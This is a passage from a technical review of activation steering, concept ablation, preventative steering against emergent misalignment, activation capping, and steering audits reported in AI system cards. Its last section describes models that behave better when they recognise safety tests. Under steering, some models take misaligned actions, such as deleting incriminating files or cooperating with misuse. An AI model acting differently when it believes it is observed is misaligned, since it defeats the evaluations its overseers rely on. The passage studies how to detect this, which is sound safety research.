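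These losses probably overstate how much the models depend on parity alone. INLP deleted dozens of the 128 dimensions in the small models, often as many as 100, so it may also have removed other information the models need, as in the BERT experiments. Jiang's warning applies less to mean projection and LEACE. Either method would hide parity from new linear probes by deleting one direction, so it would test more precisely whether the models need parity.

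In one run, INLP at the model's last layer reduced a new probe's accuracy on parity to 51.4 percent after 23 projections, but the model still solved the task. Only a normalisation step and a linear output layer normally follow the last layer, so the output layer must have been using something that the probe failed to find.

### Removing shared content from a steering vector

Projection can also remove an unwanted direction from a steering vector before the vector is added to the activations. In *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering*, Xenos, Plitsis and colleagues (2026) added a confound to the examples for ten concepts by drawing about 90 percent of them from one topic. The steering vectors then had a cosine of 0.849 with the topic direction, and the steering score fell from 0.565 to 0.306. Projecting the known topic direction out of the vectors raised the score to 0.583.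 Their own method, which needs no topic labels, keeps directions along which the target concept varies more than the other concepts do, and it scored 0.543.

In their risk-taking tests, Kocielnik and colleagues compared removing a direction from the added vector with removing it from the activations. Editing the vector shows which part of it produces the effect. Editing the activations at every layer shows whether the effect depends on the direction anywhere in the later computation, even if the added vector doesn't contain it.

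One experiment used some vectors built from instructions to take or avoid risks in a card or balloon game, and others built from the model's own choices in the game. Removing twelve "shortcut" directions, such as a preference for large numbers, left the instruction vectors with 32 percent of their effect on behaviour and the choice vectors with 74 percent. Most of what seemed to be a general preference for risk in the instruction vectors was therefore a cue about quantities.

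The instruction vectors and choice vectors otherwise overlapped little. Removing each kind's directions from the other kind left 92 percent of the behavioural effects. But when the researchers removed those directions from the activations at every layer, only 61 percent of the instruction vectors' effect and 40 percent of the choice vectors' effect remained. Vectors that barely overlap where they are added to the model can therefore depend on the same later computation.

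Removing groups of directions one at a time was also misleading. Vectors built from descriptions of risk-loving people changed the models' answers to questionnaires, as did several other groups of directions. The vectors kept 72 percent of their effect on average when the researchers removed one of these other groups from them, but only 7 percent when the researchers removed all of them together, so each group could apparently substitute for the others.

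### Angle, length and side effects

Adding a vector to an activation changes both the activation's length and its angle to the concept direction. *A Geometric Account of Activation Steering through Angle-Norm Decomposition* (Aparin and Gaintseva, 2026) separated the two effects in seven language models. Probes for truthfulness, sentiment and toxicity worked about as well on activations rescaled to length one as on the originals. Probes that used only the length were close to chance, so the concepts were encoded mainly in the angle.

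But the length of the activations affected how fluently the models wrote. If an activation starts at right angles to the concept direction, adding enough of the direction to reach a cosine of 0.7 makes the activation 40 percent longer, while rotating it to the same cosine leaves its length unchanged. At strong settings, rotation raised *perplexity* (a measure of how badly a model predicts ordinary text) much more than addition did. Making the rotated activations 20 percent longer lowered perplexity by a factor of about 1.8 and changed the scores for the steered concept by no more than about 2.5 points.

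Aparin and Gaintseva suggest that a longer activation has more room for other information. In models such as Llama, however, each layer first rescales its input to a standard length, so making the activation 20 percent longer doesn't change what the next layer computes. The extra length matters because later layers add their outputs to the activation, and those outputs change a longer activation proportionally less. It may therefore help by reducing the effect of later layers' reactions to an unusual input.

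The experiments did not include projection, which shortens activations. An activation with a cosine of 0.1 to the removed direction loses only 0.5 percent of its length, while one with a cosine of 0.7 loses 29 percent. The experiments covered one layer per model and only mean-difference directions, so the best length may differ for other layers or other kinds of directions.

Steering also changes behaviours unintentionally. *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering* (2026) measured how steering each of 67 behaviours affected the others in three models. Side effects were widespread and often asymmetric. For example, steering behaviour A could strengthen B while steering B weakened A. The cosine similarity between steering directions explained at most 23 percent of these effects. It could not explain the asymmetry because it is the same in either order.

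Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Minimizing Collateral Damage in Activation Steering*, try to limit side effects using the covariance structure of ordinary activations. They define the collateral damage of an edit that moves an activation by Δ as ΔᵀΣΔ, where Σ is the average of xxᵀ over activations x from ordinary text. If these activations have mean zero, Σ is their covariance matrix.

With the earlier matrix (3, 1; 1, 1), lowering the first coordinate by 1 causes damage of 3. Lowering it by 1 and raising the second coordinate by 1 causes damage of only 2, although the activation moves further. The COAST method searches for the edited activation that causes the least damage while keeping the original length and having a chosen cosine with the steering direction.

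On six benchmarks with a Qwen model, collateral damage and accuracy had a correlation below −0.9. This support for the formula is limited because the plain squared distance might have correlated just as well. The points came from steering at different strengths, and stronger steering both moves activations further and lowers accuracy. In a more informative comparison with ordinary rotation, which ignores covariance, COAST changed benchmark accuracy by between −0.25 and +0.33 points in four models, averaged over steering strengths. Accounting for covariance therefore made little difference to accuracy once both methods preserved length. The formula also favours directions in which ordinary activations hardly vary, and movement in these directions may produce activations unlike any the model normally computes.

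### Self-repair

Later layers can partly offset an edit. *The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) found that when the output of one attention layer (a layer that moves information between tokens) was removed, another layer compensated. It also found late layers that lower the score of the model's most likely next token. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) found compensation across ordinary training text even after removing a single attention head, one of the parallel units in such a layer, though the compensation was imperfect and noisy.

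Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue in *Every Ablation Is a Dose* that the components that compensate for an ablation were already active before it. Researchers have often described them as backups that switch on after damage. The study tested four models that judged statements true or false. In each model, one or two neurons carried more than half of the effect on the answer. The study varied the signal from these neurons along a scale λ. At λ = 1 the signal is normal, at 0 it no longer distinguishes true from false, and at −1 it has the value from the opposite statement.

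For λ between −1 and 1, a later component's contribution to the answer was approximately a constant plus γλ. Of 81 later components, 68 had a slope γ reliably different from zero, and 52 of those slopes were negative. Ahmad and colleagues call these 52 components *counterweights*. Suppose the core contributes 10λ to the correct answer and a counterweight contributes −3λ. Normally, λ is 1 and the total is 7. Setting λ to 0 removes both contributions, so the total falls by 7, which is less than the 10 the core had contributed, even though the counterweight neither switched on nor changed its rule.

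The same scale shows how large a change projection makes. In the example for ACE, the component along d was 9 with the behaviour and 7 without it. For an input with the behaviour, setting the component to the midpoint, 8, corresponds to λ = 0. ACE with α = 0 sets it to 7 (λ = −1), and plain projection sets it to 0 (λ = −8). The straight-line rule holds only between −1 and 1, so it can't predict the effect of plain projection. If that effect is strong, the cause may be this overshoot rather than the loss of the concept.

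The straight-line rule may not cover every case of self-repair. Ahmad and colleagues studied only one task in most of their models, and they selected components whose weights point towards words about truth. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) searched for backups by first removing the set of components that mainly performs a task (its main circuit), then removing others as well. This identified the known backups with an AUC of about 0.94. Removing other sets of components that did similar damage gave an AUC of only 0.40, so the backups responded to the loss of a particular circuit rather than to damage in general.

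Models can also recover from an added direction while it is still active. McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026), in *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, steered models towards irrelevant topics. In 3.8 percent of cases, Llama-3.3-70B interrupted itself, saying something like "wait, that's not right", and returned to the question. Smaller models did this less often.

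If projecting out a direction at one layer changes nothing, the model may not use the concept, or later layers may rebuild the deleted component from what remains. In Jiang's example, a layer that copies the second coordinate into the first turns (0, y) back into (y, y). Counterweights may also hide part of the effect, or the direction may be wrong because of a confound or sampling error.

After removing a concept's direction at one layer, researchers can train a new probe on the edited activations to test whether the concept is still available there, and measure the component along the direction at later layers to see whether it has returned. Projecting the direction out at every later layer prevents its return, but also deletes anything else those layers represent along it. This makes a drop in performance harder to attribute to the concept than a drop after an edit at one layer.

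## Uses in training and in audits of released models

The interventions in the last section left the model's weights frozen. During training, the weights adapt to an edit, which can cancel or reverse its effect.

### How training adapts to an edit

Suppose a model's activations have a component of 0 along a direction v that represents an unwanted trait, and fine-tuning (further training on a smaller dataset) rewards a component of 3. Without an edit, training adjusts the weights to produce a component of 3. If the developer subtracts 2v from every activation during training, the weights must produce 5 to leave 3 after the subtraction. When the developer stops subtracting, the model has more of the trait than ordinary training would have given it. Adding 3v during training works better, because the weights then don't need to change to reach the rewarded component. If the developer adds 5v,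 training adjusts the weights to produce −2, and the model leans away from the trait once the addition stops.

Training can shift a network's activations in a particular direction. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) trained student models on number sequences written by a steered model. Within 1,000 training steps, the students' activations had shifted in a direction similar to the steering vector, with a similarity above 0.5 for every trait. This happened even when the vector was random.

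With projection, there is no constant along d for the weights to cancel. If Px replaces x, the gradient of the loss with respect to x is P times the gradient with respect to Px, so it has no component along d. Training therefore gets no signal through this layer to change x's component along d. But the model can still learn to use any other direction that carries the concept. In Jiang's example of a model that stores a value twice, training can teach a later layer to rely on the remaining copy. Later layers can also learn to write the concept back along d.

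Projection around the origin also deletes the average component. If that average was 7 and a later layer relied on it, training can compensate by adding a bias. When the developer stops projecting, the layer then receives both the 7 and the bias. Projecting around the mean avoids this because it leaves the average in place.

### Concept ablation fine-tuning

Helena Casademunt and colleagues introduced *concept ablation fine-tuning* (CAFT) in 2025. It projects unwanted directions out of the activations during fine-tuning but not at deployment. One use is to counter *emergent misalignment*, in which a model fine-tuned on narrowly harmful data, such as bad medical advice, starts giving harmful answers on unrelated subjects.

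Riché, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Inoculation Adapters*, describe the original procedure as follows:

1. Fine-tune the model on the data once and record how its activations change.
2. Find the main directions of change with PCA, or use a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks activations down into many separate features.
3. Have a person or a language model read the texts that activate each direction most, and select the directions that represent the unwanted concept.
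4. Fine-tune the original model again while projecting the span of these directions out of the activations at the chosen layers.

During fine-tuning, a linear layer after the projection reads only the projected activations. Plain gradient descent changes each row of the layer's weight matrix by a combination of these activations, so the change has no component in the deleted subspace. When the deleted component returns at deployment, the layer responds to it as it did before fine-tuning. This no longer holds exactly with low-rank adapters (small trainable matrices added to frozen weights), which Riché and colleagues used, because the adapters start from random values that can respond to the deleted directions.

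*Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) compares CAFT with stopping training early. In its experiments, models had learned an average of 93 percent of the intended task before emergent misalignment appeared. According to the paper, CAFT offers a better trade-off than early stopping but requires interpretability work for each model.

### Preventative steering

*Preventative steering* comes from Anthropic's 2025 paper on persona vectors, by Runjin Chen and colleagues. A persona vector is the difference in mean activations between responses that show a trait and those that show its opposite. The developer adds ε times this vector to the activations while training the model on data containing the trait, and stops at deployment. This uses the adaptation described in the first example.

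In *Shifting the Gradient*, Grant, Gillioz and colleagues (2026) tested the method mainly on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. They trained it on malicious answers and added an "evil" vector at one layer. Another language model then scored the trained model's answers for evil from 0 to 100.

| Strength ε during training | Evil score afterwards |
|---|---|
| 0 | 91.7 |
| 1 | 63.3 |
| 2 | 33.3 |
| 9 | 2.8 |

The protection depends on the vector's direction. A random vector of the same length as the evil vector at ε = 2 left the score at 98 percent of its undefended value, and a sycophancy vector left it at 95 percent.

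The weights did learn an opposite shift. Once the added vector was removed after training at ε = 2, the model's activations lay 7.0 units lower along the evil vector than the original model's. After training without preventative steering, they lay 5.7 units higher. Preventative steering also helped a model that was already evil. Further training on malicious data left its score 61 points lower with the vector than without it.

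Training must also have taught the model the trait in ways other than a constant shift. Before training, the loss on the malicious data was lowest at ε = 0.75. If the trait were a single constant component, adding 0.75 times the vector would leave nothing to learn, and adding more would make training push the model away from evil. But the model still scored 63.3 for evil after training at ε = 1.

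Grant and colleagues also tried editing only the gradient, adding nothing to the activations. At every layer, they removed the gradient's component along the evil vector. After one pass through the data, the model's evil score was 89.6, almost the same as the 90.0 from ordinary training, because the rest of the gradient was enough to teach the trait. This doesn't show that CAFT fails, since CAFT also deletes the component from the activations passed to later layers. When they instead forced the gradient's component to push away from evil, the score was 0.5, but this isn't a practical defence because the model became incoherent when it continued beyond one pass.

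Preventative steering can also stop a model from learning things it should learn. In one test, every malicious answer was in capital letters, a harmless habit the model was meant to learn. At a steering strength of ε = 2, the evil score fell from 91.9 to 37.5, and the share of capitals fell from 99.4 to 50.8 percent. Strengths of 3 or more prevented nearly all the evil behaviour but also blocked the capitals. *In-Training Defenses against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models* (2025) also notes that the method makes it harder for a model to learn the narrow behaviour in its training data.

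The benefit also varied with the trait and the model. For hallucination (making up facts), the score fell only from 99.3 to 86.0. With the evil data, Llama-3.1-8B still scored 55.8 after preventative steering.

### A direct comparison

Riché and colleagues compared CAFT with preventative steering in nine experiments on models with 7 to 70 billion parameters from five families. Each training set combined a desired trait with an undesired one. In one experiment, they trained a model on dangerous advice about extreme sports, written in French. They wanted it to learn to answer in French without becoming harmful in general.

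On average, preventative steering gave a better trade-off than CAFT between keeping the desired trait and suppressing the undesired one. In three experiments, prompts could not reliably bring out the undesired trait before training. Preventative steering worked in two of these, where the traits were hate speech and writing in a cipher. CAFT did only slightly better than *inoculation prompting*, which asks for the undesired trait in the prompt during training and was among the weakest methods there.

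The comparison favoured preventative steering. Riché and colleagues tried it at two strengths and kept the one that worked better. In the four experiments on emergent misalignment, they also reported the best of three vectors. They made no such selection for CAFT. Their version of CAFT also took its directions from a model trained on separate examples of the undesired trait, rather than from one fine-tuned on the task data. They examined only the five leading directions at each of three layers and skipped a layer if a language model judged none of them relevant. This may have left much of the trait in place. The confidence intervals were also wide, so the result is weak evidence that adding a vector is better than projecting one out.

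Riché and colleagues' own method, *inoculation adapters*, did better on average than either. The developer first trains a low-rank adapter to produce the undesired trait, then keeps it attached and frozen while training a second adapter on the task, and removes the first adapter at deployment. The principle is the same as in preventative steering, but a steering vector is constant, while an adapter can respond differently to each input. However, the basic version suppressed more of the desired trait than preventative steering did.

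### Activation capping

Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, edit a deployed model's activations only when the component along a particular direction is too low. This direction runs from the model's average activation when playing characters, such as a ghost or a pirate, to its average activation as the ordinary assistant. The models they tested drifted away from the assistant end in long conversations about a user's emotional problems or the model's own consciousness.

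*Activation capping* sets a minimum τ for the component along this direction:

h′ = h − v · min(v·h − τ, 0),

where v has length one. With τ = 7, a component of 9 stays at 9 and a component of 4 becomes 7. Below the threshold, capping is a projection that puts back a fixed value, as affine concept editing does. Above it, capping changes nothing. A fixed addition of 3v would also raise the 4 to 7, but it would push the 9 to 12.

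Lu and colleagues set τ at the 25th percentile of the components in a large set of responses, some in character and some as the assistant. They report that this is close to the assistant's average. If the assistant's components are spread evenly around that average, the cap changes about half of the assistant's ordinary activations, as well as extreme ones.

Researchers tested capping on 1,100 prompts that ask a model to play a character willing to help with something harmful. Capping one layer was not enough, so they capped 8 of the 64 layers in Qwen 3 32B and 16 of the 80 in Llama 3.3 70B. This reduced harmful responses by nearly 60 percent without lowering overall performance on tests of instruction following, general knowledge, mathematics and emotional intelligence. The 60 percent figure is probably somewhat too high, because they used the same kinds of tests to choose the layers and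 the threshold.

Lu and colleagues also replayed several conversations that had gone badly. In one, Llama had endorsed a simulated user's wish to leave the world behind. With capping, it recognised the user's distress and suggested contact with other people. The user's messages stayed the same, so the replay doesn't show how a real conversation would have continued. The study used models smaller than the leading commercial ones and did not test any in a reasoning mode.

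### Steering audits in system cards

A language model that detects a safety test may behave better in it than in real use. Anthropic has therefore steered its models away from representations of being tested to check whether they then misbehave more. It reports the results in *system cards*, the documents that developers publish about a model's capabilities and safety.

Anthropic's 2025 *Claude Sonnet 4.5 system card* describes the operation as steering "along the opposite of the vector direction" at every token. It gives no formula, but the wording describes fixed subtraction rather than projection. Anthropic tried 14 vectors. Ten were sparse-autoencoder features with labels such as "fake or suspicious content". The other four were differences between the activations for two prompts, for example one stating that the assistant is being tested and one stating that it is having a conversation.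 The controls were ten random features of the same length as the chosen ones.

| Test | Unedited model mentions being tested | Misaligned actions, unedited | Misaligned actions, steered | Misaligned actions, older Claude Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opportunities for misconduct, 100 prompts | over 80% | 0 | at most 8–9% | about 11% |
| Research sabotage, 50 prompts | 100% | 0 | up to a few percent | over 40% |
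| Financial crimes | 10% | 0 | 0 | not given |

On the first test, every vector made the model mention testing less often, but with most of them the rate of misaligned actions stayed at or below 5 percent. The random features reduced mentions of testing less and caused no misaligned actions. In one steered run, the model deleted incriminating files without discussing whether it should. Anthropic suggests that the steering may have put the model into a mode of taking every available action, or may have impaired its reasoning.

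Anthropic concluded that the model's good behaviour depended partly on recognising tests. It also stressed that the steered model still behaved at least about as well as earlier models without steering. The controls support the first conclusion better for the features than for the differences between prompts. Anthropic did not adjust those differences to the same length, so the random features don't show the effect of steering with random vectors as large as those differences.

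An earlier version of Sonnet 4.5 reacted much more strongly to the same steering, and in some cases it misbehaved more often than Sonnet 4. Auditors can therefore learn little about one version by testing another, even when both come from the same training run.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 describes a similar audit and calls the operation "negative steering", again without a formula. This time Anthropic used four differences between prompts and steered at every layer. The controls were differences between neutral sentences, such as one about a train arriving and one about a train leaving. The steering strength was a tenth of the average activation length in the middle layer. These changes add up in the residual stream, so ten layers with vectors of that length pointing the same way would shift it by the full length of a typical activation.

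Only steering with the vector for testing versus conversation moderately increased misaligned behaviour in simulated conversations run by an automated auditor. The steered model cooperated more with misuse and with harmful instructions from whoever had set it up. It misbehaved more than the unsteered Opus 4.5 but less than the unsteered Sonnet 4.5. Misalignment stayed near zero in separate tests of blackmail, research sabotage and framing people for crimes. Scores on a biology test did not change significantly, so Anthropic found no evidence that the model was hiding its abilities.

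Anthropic offered two possible interpretations. Opus 4.6 may help with misuse more readily in real use than in tests. Alternatively, the model may recognise misuse partly by checking whether a request is a test, which it would also do with real requests. Subtraction cannot distinguish these interpretations because it would weaken the model's suspicion in either case.

Anthropic repeated the experiment for Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. According to *An In-Depth Analysis of the Claude Mythos System Card*, steering again increased the model's cooperation with misuse and harmful instructions. In June, Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 5's internal representations could largely distinguish tests from real use, but that awareness of being tested had so far affected its behaviour only modestly.

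The choice of controls may matter more than auditors assume. The news site gentic.news reports that when the Opus 4.6 method was replicated in a blackmail scenario, the control vectors changed behaviour as much as the test-awareness vectors did. If this holds more widely, a rise in misbehaviour under steering could come simply from disturbing the activations, and comparing a single vector with a few controls would not be enough.

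Another problem is that the steered model may be in a state that occurs neither in tests nor in real use. For Opus 4.6, Anthropic chose roughly the greatest steering strength that kept garbled or otherwise unusual outputs negligible, rather than the strength that would shift activations from their test values to those in real use. Affine concept editing could instead set the component to its average in real use, which would come closer to what the audit is meant to test.

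None of these audits can show that the model has lost the information that it is being tested. Fixed subtraction leaves the difference between tests and real use intact at the first layer edited, though later layers can shrink or enlarge it. For Opus 4.6, Anthropic used an *activation oracle*, a model that describes activations in words. In the blackmail test, steering nearly eliminated explicit mentions of being tested, but the oracle's descriptions still showed signs of awareness for a fairly high share of responses. The drop in those signs may overstate how much awareness was lost, because Anthropic does not describe retraining the oracle on steered activations. A stricter check would train a new probe on the steered activations to distinguish tests from real use, but neither the Sonnet 4.5 audit nor the Opus 4.6 audit included this check.
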